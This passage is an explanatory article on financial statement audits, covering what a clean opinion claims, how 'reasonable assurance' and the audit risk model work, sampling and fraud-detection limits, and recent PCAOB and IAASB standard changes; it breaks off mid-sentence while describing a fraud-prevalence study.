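# What "reasonable assurance" means in auditing, why signed audit opinions fail, and what this implies for attesting AI-produced analyses

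## What does an auditor's opinion say, and to whom?

In an audit of financial statements, an independent accounting firm examines a company's accounts and gives a written opinion on whether they are fair. The company's management prepares the accounts. Shareholders, lenders and others rely on them without seeing the company's books, and the auditor's opinion is meant to give them grounds for doing so. US federal law has required listed companies to publish audited accounts for more than 90 years, according to the *Investor Bulletin* (2025) on why audits matter from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Independent reviewers could in principle sign opinions on other kinds of statement too, including analyses that AI systems produce. The value of those opinions would depend on what signing commits an auditor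 to in a financial audit, which is narrower than the word "audited" may suggest.

### The accounts and their readers

Financial statements describe a company's resources and obligations at one date, and how these changed over a period. Under most accounting rules, a full set contains a balance sheet (what the company owns and owes), an income statement (what it earned and spent), a statement of changes in equity (how the owners' stake moved), a cash flow statement, and notes explaining the figures. The information is historical, but much of it is estimated, because management must judge how many customers will fail to pay, how long a machine will last, and what a pending lawsuit may cost.

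Management is the preparer, the party that makes the statement under examination. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2023) is the Irish regulator's version of the basic international auditing standard. Under it, an auditor may accept an engagement only if management agrees that it is responsible for preparing the accounts, for the internal controls needed to keep serious errors out of them, and for giving the auditor all relevant information and free access to staff. The audit does not relieve management of these responsibilities, so management is still responsible for the accounts if they turn out to be wrong.

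The intended users are a wider group. The PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the US standard on an auditor's general duties, lists them as including existing and potential shareholders, bondholders, lenders and other creditors. A bondholder cannot count the stock in the company's warehouse or call its bank. The PCAOB therefore says the auditor's obligation to protect investors goes beyond the relationship with management or the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees financial reporting. US auditors must address their report to the shareholders and the board, and may add other addressees. Lenders and future investors will often read the report even though it is not addressed to them.

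### The yardstick

Whether a profit figure is right depends on rules about when a sale counts, how fast a building loses value and which debts belong on the balance sheet. Accountants call a set of such rules a financial reporting framework. The two best known are International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), issued by the International Accounting Standards Board, and US Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (US GAAP). A misstatement is a difference between what the company reported and what its framework requires, and can arise from error or fraud.

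An auditor's opinion can depend on which accounting framework the company uses. Suppose a company carries its property at appraised values that exceed what it paid. US GAAP caps the value at cost less depreciation, and the PCAOB uses this practice in its example of an adverse opinion, in which the auditor concludes that the accounts are not fairly presented. IFRS lets a company choose to carry property at a regularly updated fair value, so the same figure could be acceptable under that framework.

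A misstatement is material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions that users make based on the accounts. Auditors judge this by size and by nature. An error that is tiny next to total sales may still be material if it turns a small loss into a small profit, and several errors that are immaterial individually may be material together. IAASA states that the auditor is not responsible for detecting misstatements that are immaterial to the accounts as a whole. Accounts can therefore contain many small mistakes and still deserve a clean opinion, meaning one without reservations (formally "unqualified" or "unmodified").

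### A clean report, part by part

Most of a clean report is standard wording. The PCAOB's *AS 3101*, which governs clean reports on US-listed companies, requires the opinion to be the first section. That section names the company, lists the statements and their dates, and states that, in the auditor's opinion, the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects," the company's financial position, results and cash flows, in conformity with the named framework. This wording limits the claim to a professional judgement that the accounts as a whole follow one particular set of rules, apart from errors too small to be material.

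In the *basis for opinion*, which comes next, the auditor states that management is responsible for the accounts, that the auditor is responsible for expressing an opinion on them, and that securities law and professional rules require the auditor to be independent of the company. The auditor also states that professional standards required planning and carrying out the work to obtain reasonable assurance (a high but not absolute level) that the accounts are free of material misstatement. The auditor then briefly describes the work, which includes examining evidence "on a test basis", meaning that the auditor checked selected items rather than every transaction.

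Some of that evidence comes from inside the company, in invoices, contracts and ledgers, and some comes from outside. External confirmation is evidence that the auditor obtains directly from a third party, such as a bank stating the balance it holds for the company or a customer stating how much it owes. The procedure is valuable because the reply doesn't pass through the hands of the people under examination, as a bank statement supplied by management does.

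Auditors must weigh all the evidence with professional scepticism, which combines a questioning mind, alertness to signs of error or fraud, and critical assessment. Under PCAOB standards, the auditor assumes neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest, does not settle for evidence that is less than persuasive, and considers the auditor's own possible bias as well as management's. Under the international standard, auditors may accept records and documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. When they do, they must investigate further, so the duty depends heavily on what counts as a reason. IAASA gives the warning example of a material figure that rests entirely on a single, easily forged document at a company with other signs of fraud risk.

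The *critical audit matters*, which the international standards call key audit matters, come after the basis for the opinion. The US definition covers any matter that the auditor communicated, or had to communicate, to the audit committee, that relates to a material account or disclosure, and that involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment". The auditor explains why each one was difficult and how the audit dealt with it. The PCAOB expects most audits to have at least one, though it exempts some kinds of company, such as recently listed "emerging growth" companies. These passages are the least standardised part of the report and probably the most informative. They do not change the opinion, and the PCAOB forbids wording that would imply a separate opinion on the matter or reduce the auditor's responsibility for it. When the board introduced the section in 2017,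 it kept the opinion itself as pass or fail, as a summary on the legal news site JD Supra pointed out.

The US report describes the responsibilities of management and the auditor in its basis for opinion section. Reports in the international format describe them at greater length under separate headings. The Irish version, IAASA's *ISA 700* (2023), requires the auditor to tell readers that reasonable assurance does not guarantee that the audit will detect a material misstatement, and to explain what "material" means.

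The report ends with the *signature*. In the United States, the firm signs and adds the city, the date and the year it began serving as the company's auditor. The firm names the partner in charge in a separate filing with the PCAOB and may also name them in the report. International standards require the partner's name in the report for listed companies, unless this would create a significant threat to the partner's security. An auditor may not date the report before obtaining enough evidence to support the opinion, and evidence that the people in charge of the company have taken responsibility for the accounts.

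### When the opinion is not clean

Auditors have three alternatives to a clean opinion, and the PCAOB's *AS 3105* provides example wording for each. The choice depends on whether the auditor found something wrong or could not determine whether anything was wrong, and on how much of the accounts is affected.

| Opinion | What the auditor concludes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The accounts are fair in all material respects | A retailer's accounts contain a few small errors that would change nobody's decision |
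| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated matter | A company leaves certain lease obligations off its balance sheet, but the rest is fair |
| Adverse | The accounts as a whole are not fair | A company carries property above cost and omits deferred taxes, which distorts assets, profit and equity |
| Disclaimer | The auditor cannot form an opinion | A company never counted its inventory, and its records allow no other check |

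An auditor can also issue a qualified opinion when evidence is missing, if the possible effects are limited. The PCAOB's example is a single foreign investment for which the auditor could not obtain audited accounts.

The rules on wording are strict, apparently to keep auditors from blurring bad news. A qualified opinion should contain the word "except" or "exception"; the PCAOB rejects "subject to" as not clear or forceful enough. An auditor who believes that the accounts depart materially from the framework may not disclaim an opinion instead of saying so. An auditor who does disclaim should not list the procedures carried out, since the list might overshadow the disclaimer, and may not give an opinion on individual items in the accounts. If management imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim.

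### Fair accounts of an unsound company

Many auditors outside the United States write that accounts "give a true and fair view" where American auditors write "present fairly". ISCA's *SSA 700 (Revised)* (2024), the Singapore accountancy institute's version of the international standard on audit reports, treats the two phrases as equivalent. Both mean a little more than that the accounts follow the rules, because under a fair presentation framework management may have to disclose more than the rules specifically require and, in extremely rare cases, may have to depart from a rule because following it would mislead.

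Neither phrase means that the company is sound. IAASA states that the opinion does not give assurance about the company's future viability or how efficiently or effectively management has run it. A badly run company can publish fair accounts that show its sales shrinking.

The two are hardest to separate when it comes to *going concern*, the accounting assumption that the company will stay in business for the foreseeable future. The assumption affects the figures, because a company about to close would value its assets at what a quick sale would bring. The auditor therefore has to assess whether the assumption is appropriate. If it isn't and management uses it anyway, the opinion must be adverse. If it is appropriate but the company's survival is in serious doubt, a company that properly discloses the doubt can receive a clean opinion, with a separate section drawing readers' attention to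 the problem. Otherwise, the opinion is qualified or adverse.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international auditing standards, has tightened these rules. IAASB (2025) presented the revised standard as a response to corporate failures that had raised questions about auditors' responsibilities. Auditors will have to report on going concern even when they see no material uncertainty. They must also state that their conclusions are based on evidence up to the date of the report and are not a guarantee that the company will survive (IAASB, *Reporting Going Concern Matters in the Auditor's Report*, 2025). The standard applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for companies whose financial year is the calendar year, it will first apply to audits of the 2027 accounts.

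Auditors treat other uncertainties similarly. Nobody can have conclusive evidence today of how a lawsuit will end next year, so the auditor does not look for it. The PCAOB asks the auditor to judge whether the evidence that exists, or should exist, supports management's analysis of the uncertainty and its presentation in the accounts. If it does, a clean opinion is ordinarily appropriate. The auditor is vouching that the estimate is reasonable given the available evidence, and the estimate may still turn out badly wrong.

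### Who sets the rules, inspects, appoints and pays

A separate Public Interest Oversight Board supervises the IAASB. Each country adopts the IAASB's standards individually, often with local additions, as in Ireland and Singapore. The PCAOB, which Congress created, sets the auditing standards for companies listed in the United States. It also inspects the firms that apply them and disciplines those that break the rules. Elsewhere, national regulators usually handle these tasks.

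Inspections also rely on sampling. Every year the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it generally inspects the others at least once every three years. Its *Investor Bulletin* (2025) reports that staff inspected over 230 firms and looked at more than 900 audits in 2024. Inspectors choose most audits because they see a heightened risk of misstatement, pick the rest at random, and review only portions of each. High deficiency rates are therefore hard to generalise to all audits. The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* also cautions that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. The auditor may have done too little work on figures that were correct. The board publishes deficiencies in individual audits, but by law it can publish criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to address them within 12 months. *PCAOB chair plans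 to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans in June 2026 to revamp the inspection programme.

Shareholders often formally appoint the auditor. Irish companies do this at the annual general meeting, and for listed companies and other "public interest entities" the auditor's report must state who made the appointment and how long the auditor has served continuously. At a US-listed company, the audit committee selects the auditor and shareholders commonly vote to ratify the choice. Apple's *Proxy Statement 2026* (2026), for example, lists such a vote for the meeting of 24 February 2026. The company under audit pays the fee, and whether that affects the auditor's judgement is an empirical question.

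## How much assurance is "reasonable", and can it be put as a number?

A clean opinion rests on reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of assurance. Under *International Standard on Auditing 200*, published by the International Federation of Accountants, the auditor reaches that level by collecting enough good evidence to bring audit risk down to an "acceptably low level". Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially misstated. The American definition of reasonable assurance, in AS 1000, is nearly identical, with "appropriately low" in place of "acceptably low".

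The definition is nearly circular. Assurance is reasonable when audit risk is acceptably low, and audit risk is acceptably low when the auditor has sufficient appropriate evidence. Under the international standard, the auditor uses professional judgement to decide whether the evidence is sufficient and appropriate. Neither standard gives a percentage for any of these terms.

Audit risk covers only one kind of mistake, a clean opinion on materially misstated accounts. IFAC leaves out the opposite mistake, in which the auditor says fair accounts are misstated, because it considers that risk ordinarily insignificant. It also leaves out the audit firm's business risks, such as lawsuits and bad publicity.

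### Why assurance stops short of certainty

Most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, and IFAC attributes this partly to the accounts themselves. For example, a bank's forecast of its loan losses depends on judgement, and several figures may be acceptable. More auditing cannot remove that range, because the actual losses will only be known later.

Audit procedures have limits too. Auditors test only selected items. Managers may withhold information, deliberately or not, and the auditor has no power to search their offices. People who collude can produce false documents, and IFAC states that an auditor is neither trained nor expected to be an expert in authenticating them.

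The remaining limits are time and cost. Information loses value as it ages, and users expect an opinion within a reasonable time and at a reasonable price, so auditors concentrate on the areas where they most expect misstatements. But under the international standard, difficulty, time or cost does not justify skipping a procedure that has no alternative, or accepting evidence that is less than persuasive.

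FEE's *Selected Issues in Relation to Financial Statement Audits* (2007), which the European accountancy federation wrote at the request of the European Commission, gives cost a larger role. According to the paper, each further piece of evidence adds less than the one before, and assurance is reasonable when the marginal benefit of more work equals its marginal cost. This stopping rule is coherent but hard to apply, because the benefit goes largely to investors whom the auditor never meets.

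Because of these limits, a material misstatement may come to light even after a properly conducted audit. IFAC says that finding one does not by itself indicate that the auditor broke the standards. Whether the auditor complied depends on what the auditor did, what evidence resulted and whether the report suited that evidence. Reasonable assurance is therefore a standard of conduct as well as a degree of confidence.

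### Limited assurance

Accountants also offer a cheaper service, called a review, which gives limited assurance. The accountant mostly questions management and looks for figures that seem out of line with each other or with earlier periods, and tests the underlying records much less than in an audit. The accountant then concludes only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest the accounts are materially wrong, whereas an auditor giving reasonable assurance states that the accounts are fair.

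The negative wording can be true even if the accountant checked very little, so its value depends on the work behind it. Like reasonable assurance, limited assurance has no fixed percentage. Negative assurance is also common in comfort letters, which auditors write for banks underwriting a securities sale. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* page lists a proposal of 3 November 2026 on negative assurance in these letters, with comments due by 4 January 2027.

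### The audit risk model

Auditors who want to plan with numbers usually start from a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

*Inherent risk* is how prone an item is to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. It is higher for a complicated estimate than for a rent payment. *Control risk* is the risk that the company's controls will fail to prevent or correct the misstatement in time. *Detection risk* is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss it. The auditor can assess the first two but can change only detection risk, by doing more or better work.

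Suppose an auditor wants an audit risk of 5% for the money that customers owe a company. She sets inherent risk at 100%, to be cautious, and control risk at 50%, which gives a combined risk of 50%. Detection risk may then be 10%, because 50% × 10% = 5%. If she finds that the controls don't work at all, the combined risk rises to 100% and she can accept a detection risk of only 5%. If the controls were very good and the combined risk were 20%, she could accept a detection risk of 25% and test much less.

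The 5% target is an assumption. IFAC allows but does not require auditors to use such a model, and it lets them express their risk assessments in percentages or in words. FEE regards the formula as an aid to understanding, useful for stopping auditors from adding risks they should multiply. It says nobody can determine objective values for the formula's terms in practice.

The definition of audit risk also allows two readings, because "when the accounts are materially misstated" can mean "if they are" or "and they are". Among 100 companies with the risks in the example, 50 have misstated what customers owe them, and the auditors miss the misstatement at five of those. The chance of a clean opinion given a misstatement, a conditional probability, is 5 in 50, or 10%. The chance of both a misstatement and a clean opinion, a joint probability, is 5 in 100, or 5%. The formula produces the joint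 probability. On the conditional reading, audit risk would equal detection risk, but IFAC describes audit risk as depending on inherent and control risk too.

A reader of the opinion wants to know how likely a clean opinion is to be wrong, which neither figure quite measures. Fifty-five of the 100 companies receive clean opinions (the 50 with correct figures and the five misses), so the chance is 5 in 55, or about 9%. A claim of "95% assurance" would mean little unless the speaker said which of these probabilities they meant.

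FEE also objects that the multiplication holds only if the risk of misstatement and detection risk are independent, and often they aren't. Managers who override controls to inflate sales may also prepare paperwork to fool the auditor, so the same circumstances raise both risks. Strictly, she could still multiply if she used her chance of missing the kind of misstatement this company is likely to have, but at best she can estimate how well a procedure works on ordinary errors. If the risk of misstatement is 50% and she enters a detection risk of 10% when the true figure is 60%, her audit risk is 30% instead of 5%.

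The model also deals with one assertion at a time. An assertion is a single claim in the accounts, such as that the debts owed by customers exist. FEE points out that assurance about the accounts as a whole cannot exceed assurance about the weakest assertion, and it could be much lower. With ten independent assertions, each carrying an audit risk of 5%, there would be a 40% chance that at least one contained a material error the auditor had missed (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real assertions overlap, and evidence about one often bears on another, so the risk for the whole opinion is probably below 40%, though still above 5%.

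### From a risk to a sample size

Once an auditor has chosen a detection risk, she can work out how many items to test. A common method is monetary-unit sampling, which treats every euro in an account as a separate item. The auditor draws euros at random and examines the invoice each one belongs to, so an invoice for €500,000 is 100 times as likely to be selected as one for €5,000.

Suppose a company's ledger shows that customers owe it €50 million. The auditor can tolerate an error of €1 million, expects to find no errors, and accepts a 10% risk of missing an error of that size. If €1 million of the balance is fictitious, each euro drawn at random has a 2% chance of being fictitious and a 98% chance of being genuine. The chance that *n* draws all miss the fictitious euros is 0.98ⁿ. To bring this down to 10%, the auditor needs about 2.3 × 50 = 115 items, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm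 of 10 and 50 is the balance divided by the tolerable error.

If all 115 items are correct, she can conclude, at a 10% risk of being wrong, that the balance is overstated by less than about €1 million. A single wholly fictitious invoice would raise that upper limit to about €1.7 million, and she would have to extend her work or ask for a correction. Cutting the risk to 5% takes about 150 items, and halving the tolerable error at the original 10% risk takes 230. The size of the company hardly affects the number of items needed. A company with ten times the balance and ten times the tolerable error also needs 115, which is why auditors can examine very large companies at all. The method is much weaker at detecting understatement, because a debt missing from the ledger can't be selected for the sample.

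All of this assumes that the auditor will recognise a bad item when she sees it. Suppose managers invented the €1 million of sales and forged an order, a delivery note and an invoice for each sale. Her 115 draws will still probably include at least one fake, but she will pass it because its documents agree with the ledger. Checking 1,000 items, or even every invoice, would not expose the fraud, because the other forged documents would agree with the ledger too.

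If *f* is the chance that the forgeries are good enough to pass every time, the risk of missing the fraud with a sample of *n* items is *f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.98ⁿ. When *f* is 70%, a sample of 115 leaves a risk of 73%. Testing more items reduces only the sampling risk, so no sample, however large, can bring the total below 70%.

IFAC makes the same point in words, that more evidence may not compensate for poor quality. Evidence that the forger doesn't control, such as an external confirmation, helps, but even this failed at the German payments company Wirecard, where the confirmations were forged. FEE argues strongly for the value of audits but concedes that they have "rather limited effectiveness" against sophisticated management fraud that combines collusion with outsiders and false documents.

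The IAASB considered asking more of auditors here when it revised the international standard. Its staff's *Basis for Conclusions* (2008) reports that the board kept the existing rule on accepting documents as genuine and added examples of situations that call for more scepticism. This keeps audits affordable but leaves most of the risk from good forgeries in place.

### What a reader can infer from a clean opinion

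A shareholder sees only the opinion and has to infer from it how likely the accounts are to be materially misstated. Doing this with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, requires knowing how common material misstatements are before the audit, and that figure is not in the audit report.

If 4% of companies prepare materially misstated accounts, and auditors catch 80% of these and never reject sound accounts, then 40 of every 1,000 companies have misstated accounts, of which auditors catch 32 and miss eight. Those eight receive clean opinions along with the 960 companies whose accounts are sound, so eight of the 968 clean opinions are wrong, or about 0.8%. Companies often correct the errors that auditors find and then receive clean opinions. If all 32 did so, eight of 1,000 clean opinions would be wrong, which is still about 0.8%.

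When misstatements are rare, a high proportion of correct opinions is poor evidence of good auditing. More than 99% of the clean opinions here are right, but the audits still miss one misstatement in five, and someone who signed 1,000 clean opinions without doing any audit work would have been right 96% of the time. The better measure is how far the audit lowers the reader's risk of relying on misstated accounts, which here falls from 4% to 0.8%.

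Nobody knows whether the 4% and 80% figures are right. Errors that a company corrects during the audit are usually not made public, and undiscovered misstatements cannot be counted, so researchers mainly have data on misstatements that came to light later. The result is sensitive to both figures. If 10% of accounts were misstated and auditors caught half of those, 5.3% of clean opinions would be wrong. The assumption that auditors raise no false alarms is safer, given IFAC's view of that risk. An average across all companies may also be a poor guide to any one company, because managers who intend to deceive make misstatement more likely and harder to detect.

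### Why the standards contain no percentage

IFAC calls risk assessment a matter of professional judgement "rather than a matter capable of precise measurement". FEE also argues that the evidence an auditor can obtain differs from one assertion to another, which would remain true even if measurement improved. An auditor can get a bank to confirm a cash balance, for example, but can't get anyone to confirm the outcome of a lawsuit. Reasonable assurance therefore means different levels of confidence for different parts of the same accounts, and a single percentage would presumably be too low for the cash or unattainable for the lawsuit.

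In 2008 the IAASB declined to expand its definition of reasonable assurance, although some commenters on its draft felt strongly that the definition should mention the inherent limitations of an audit. The board said that even minor changes to the wording would make people ask whether it meant to change the level of assurance, which it did not. Larger changes would have required re-examining the whole concept with regulators and national standard setters. These reasons explain why the board left the definition alone, but they do little to justify the definition itself.

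Without a number, someone still has to decide whether an auditor's judgement was good enough. Under the IAASB's draft, a judgement would have been reasonable if other experienced auditors could agree with it. The board dropped that test because a single supporter might be enough to meet it, and requiring a majority would be impracticable. Under the final standard, the test is whether the judgement reflects a competent application of accounting and auditing principles and fits the facts known to the auditor up to the date of the report.

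It is unclear how consistently auditors apply the idea. FEE maintains that common education and training lead experienced auditors to broadly similar judgements. Law (2008), in *Auditors' perceptions of reasonable assurance in audit work*, noted that auditors understand the concept differently, and surveyed them about it and about the audit risk model. They rated the model as effective regardless of rank, gender or professional certification, and Law presented this as overturning earlier British and Dutch studies. But auditors who agree that the model works can still use different levels of acceptable risk in it, so the ratings do not show that they share a number.

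Some people outside the profession are impatient with the phrase "reasonable assurance". Tabuena (2014), in *Just what is 'reasonable assurance'?*, a column for the trade publication Compliance Week, reported that many critics of audit reports think it leaves too much "wiggle room". The column compared the phrase with the burden of proof in American criminal trials. The comparison is partly apt, since "beyond a reasonable doubt" is also a demanding standard with no official percentage.

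### The dispute over AS 1000

The most recent argument about the meaning of reasonable assurance concerned the text around the definition. In March 2023, the PCAOB proposed AS 1000 to replace several standards it had taken over from the accounting profession in 2003. One of these, AS 1015, described the limits of an audit at length, including that the auditor "is not an insurer" and that the report is not a guarantee. The proposal kept the level of assurance but left out most of that description.

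Audit firms objected. The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents US public company auditors, argued that investors needed to know what an audit could not do, and that the omissions would confuse people about auditors' established legal position. It asked the board to add that auditors cannot reduce audit risk to zero, and to restore the sentence about insurers and guarantees. In its *Comment Letter Analysis* (2023), the Center counted 28 letters on the proposal, 16 of them from accounting firms and related groups. Eleven of those 16 complained about the treatment of reasonable assurance, and the US Chamber of Commerce agreed with them. The Center was a party to the dispute, but the letters are public, so anyone can check its count.

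Members of the Investor Advisory Group wanted the standard to help auditors determine whether audit risk was low enough, taking account of academic research and changes in technology. Such guidance would have made "appropriately low" more specific, but the board replied that it was outside the scope of the standard.

The PCAOB adopted the final text in May 2024, for audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. Its *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (2024) contains both the standard and a long explanation of it, and several of the old limits now appear only in the explanation.

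| Point in the old standard | Text of AS 1000 | PCAOB's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance is high but not absolute | Kept, and moved to the front | Kept |
| Auditors often rely on persuasive rather than convincing evidence | Left out | Kept |
| A properly performed audit may miss a material misstatement | Left out | Kept, with a reminder that the auditor's duty is undiminished |
| The auditor is not an insurer and the report is not a guarantee | Left out | Mentioned only as something commenters wanted |
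| A misstatement discovered later does not in itself prove a bad audit | Left out | Mentioned only as something commenters wanted |
| Auditors promise good faith and integrity, "but not infallibility" | Left out | The board calls the new wording consistent with it |

The firms were therefore right that the text had lost explicit limits. Their larger claim, that the board had expanded auditors' responsibilities, is harder to support on this point. The PCAOB stated that it had changed neither the meaning of reasonable assurance nor the requirement to obtain it, and that the missing sentences were either part of the difference between reasonable and absolute assurance or covered elsewhere in its standards. That explanation carries less weight than a rule, however. The board had proposed that auditors take into account the releases accompanying its standards, but after the firms objected, the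 final standard mentions only the board's formal auditing interpretations.

The firms did win a change on professional judgement. The proposal described professional judgement as reaching conclusions "such that" the audit complies with all professional and legal requirements. Firms feared this would create strict liability, under which any breach of a requirement would count as a failure of judgement, however careful the auditor had been. The board said it had not intended this and removed the phrase.

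The international standard still contains the sentence about misstatements discovered later, so auditors working under it can cite that sentence in their defence if a fraud is discovered a year after a clean opinion. An auditor working under AS 1000 has to argue the same point from the words "not absolute assurance" and from the board's statement that their meaning has not changed.

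## Must an auditor find fraud, and how often do audits miss it?

Auditors have to look for fraud as well as honest mistakes. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), an auditor must plan and perform the audit to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement due to fraud. The older version of the standard imposed the same duty, as do the PCAOB's standards. US law also requires every audit to include procedures designed to give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts that directly and materially affect the figures, according to *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, by the accounting staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator.

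The duty covers only frauds that materially misstate the accounts. These include false reporting, such as managers inventing sales, and thefts hidden with false records. A cashier who steals €5,000 from a large retailer has committed fraud, but the retailer's accounts are probably still fair. However, the IAASB ordinarily treats even a small fraud by senior managers as material, partly because it raises doubts about the people responsible for the company's controls. Auditors do not decide whether anyone broke the law.

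The IAASB accepts that even a proper audit may miss a material fraud, especially if people forge documents or collude. Managers are harder to catch than other employees because they can override the controls that would stop a subordinate. Auditors must therefore treat management override as a risk in every audit, however honest the managers seem. They have to test journal entries (the records used to post amounts to the ledger), look for bias in estimates, and ask whether unusual transactions have a business purpose.

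### The expectation gap

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what users expect of auditors and what auditors promise. The dispute over it goes back to at least 1896, when an English court considered the case of the Kingston Cotton Mill, whose manager had overstated its stock for years. Lord Justice Lopes held that an auditor is "a watchdog, but not a bloodhound", and the court found the auditors not liable.

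Brenda Porter's 1993 study, based on a survey in New Zealand, is the best-known attempt to measure the gap. Porter asked auditors, company officers, financial analysts, the public and others which duties auditors had, which they ought to have, and how well they performed them. She attributed 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations, 50% to standards that left out duties people could reasonably expect, and 16% to auditors who, in the respondents' view, fell short of existing standards. These shares depend on Porter's test of what is reasonable (roughly, whether a duty is worth its cost), and the survey is now very old. But if the shares are approximately right, educating the public about audits would close only about a third of the gap.

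Some critics think the profession uses the gap as an excuse. The SEC staff reported "particularly troubling feedback" that auditors often begin discussions of fraud with what they are not required to do. The staff worried that this attitude could weaken auditors' scepticism and make them less likely to detect fraud. The staff's evidence came from conversations, and they did not measure how common the attitude was or whether it affected audits. Most of the accounting firms' letters about AS 1000 fit the description, because they asked the PCAOB to restore language about the limits of an audit. But the limits are real, and a firm that hid them would mislead investors.

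### What ISA 240 (Revised) changes

The revised standard and the new going concern standard both take effect for accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has published its own revision, *ISA (UK) 240*, with the same starting date. Audits of US-listed companies follow a separate PCAOB fraud standard, AS 2401.

The IAASB's fact sheet, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), again gives corporate failures as a reason for the revision. The IAASB responds to the complaint about excuses partly by reordering the standard, which now opens with the auditor's responsibilities, ahead of management's, and covers the limits of an audit separately. The standard also states that those limits do not reduce the auditor's duty or justify accepting less than persuasive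 evidence.

Other changes affect the work itself:

- Auditors must design their fraud procedures without bias towards evidence that supports management.
- They must find out how any whistleblower programme works and how management deals with the allegations it receives.
- An allegation of fraud counts as suspected fraud once it reaches the auditor, who must then understand the matter and, unless it is clearly inconsequential, decide whether the audit plan should change.
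- Before finishing, they must reconsider whether their assessment of fraud risk still holds and whether they have enough evidence.
- In reports on listed companies, any key audit matter about fraud needs a subheading that clearly identifies it as such.

The last change is the one readers will notice. The IAASB expects fraud-related matters to ordinarily be among the most significant in an audit, so many reports may soon have such a subheading. It will mean that the risk of fraud took up much of the auditor's attention, not that the auditor found fraud. Some readers will presumably misunderstand this, which would widen the expectation gap.

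The revision goes less far on forged documents. The IAASB has removed the sentence about accepting records as genuine from the fraud standard and listed warning signs, such as an unfamiliar logo, a changed font, or an electronic file edited after it was supposedly finished. But auditors still don't have to perform procedures designed specifically to find forgeries, so a forgery with no warning signs may still go undetected.

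### Wrong, unsupported and deceived

A misstatement discovered later does not in itself prove a bad audit, so it helps to separate whether the accounts were materially misstated from whether the auditor did the work the standards require.

| | Accounts fair | Accounts materially misstated |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor did the required work** | The opinion is right and supported | The opinion is wrong, but the audit was sound and someone deceived the auditor |
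| **Auditor did not do the required work** | The opinion is unsupported and happens to be right | The opinion is wrong and unsupported |

Audit firms accused of missing a fraud usually say they were deceived, as EY did after Wirecard collapsed. A company's collapse does not show whether the auditor was deceived despite doing its work properly or missed the fraud because its work was poor, so someone has to examine the audit work to find out.

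If an auditor signs an opinion without enough evidence, readers learn nothing from the signature, even when the accounts are fair. The opinion didn't mislead them about the company, but the auditor would have signed it even if the accounts had been false.

Regulators can punish such opinions without proving that the accounts were wrong. In *Sanctions against Ernst & Young LLP and Richard Wilson* (2025), the FRC announced penalties over EY's audits of the 2017 and 2018 accounts of Thomas Cook, a British travel group that collapsed in 2019. Much of the case concerned goodwill, the amount by which the price of an acquired business exceeds the value of its identifiable net assets. A company must write goodwill down if the business can no longer justify the figure. Thomas Cook carried £2.6 billion of it, about 40% of its total assets, and the test for a write-down depended on management's forecasts.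 The FRC said that EY and Wilson, the partner in charge, did not examine those forecasts with enough scepticism in either year. In the 2018 audit, they also failed to challenge management adequately on whether the group had enough cash and could stay within the terms of its loans, so they could not conclude whether there was serious doubt about its survival.

The FRC concluded that both audits had failed to obtain reasonable assurance. It did not assert that any figure was misstated or that Thomas Cook was wrong to prepare its accounts as a going concern, nor did it suggest that the breaches were deliberate or reckless. EY and Wilson admitted serious breaches, and 25% discounts reduced their fines to £4.875 million and £105,000. The case belongs in the bottom row of the table, but the FRC's findings don't establish which column it belongs in.

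### How many frauds do auditors find?

Critics of auditors most often cite a figure from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. For *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest edition of its Report to the Nations, the ACFE asked members to describe the largest insider fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. External audits first detected 2% of the 2,402 usable cases. Tips detected 43%, internal audit 15% and management review 13%, while 4% came to light by accident. A lack of audits cannot explain the result, because 83% of the victims had external audits of their accounts when the fraud occurred.

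The 2% figure is still a poor measure of how well auditors do their job. Theft or misuse of assets occurred in 90% of the cases and false financial statements in only 6%. The median loss was $104,000, which would be immaterial in the accounts of most large companies, so auditors had no duty to find many of these frauds. The frauds they did find had a median loss of $334,000. The sample is also skewed, because most respondents worked in-house, only 2% were external auditors, and undiscovered frauds could not be included. The ACFE figures are better evidence that users should rarely expect an audit to expose an ordinary theft.

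Research on large companies mostly avoids the problem of small thefts. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that detection did not rely on auditors, investors or the SEC, and that employees, the media and industry regulators played important parts. This is more damaging to auditors, although the study leaves out any fraud that an auditor stopped before the company published its accounts.

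Neither study can measure how many frauds stay hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates this using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to examine these companies closely, as did journalists, investors and short sellers (who profit when a share price falls). Managers who had begun a fraud before December 2001 could not have planned for this scrutiny.

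The method needs two assumptions: that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. It then follows that

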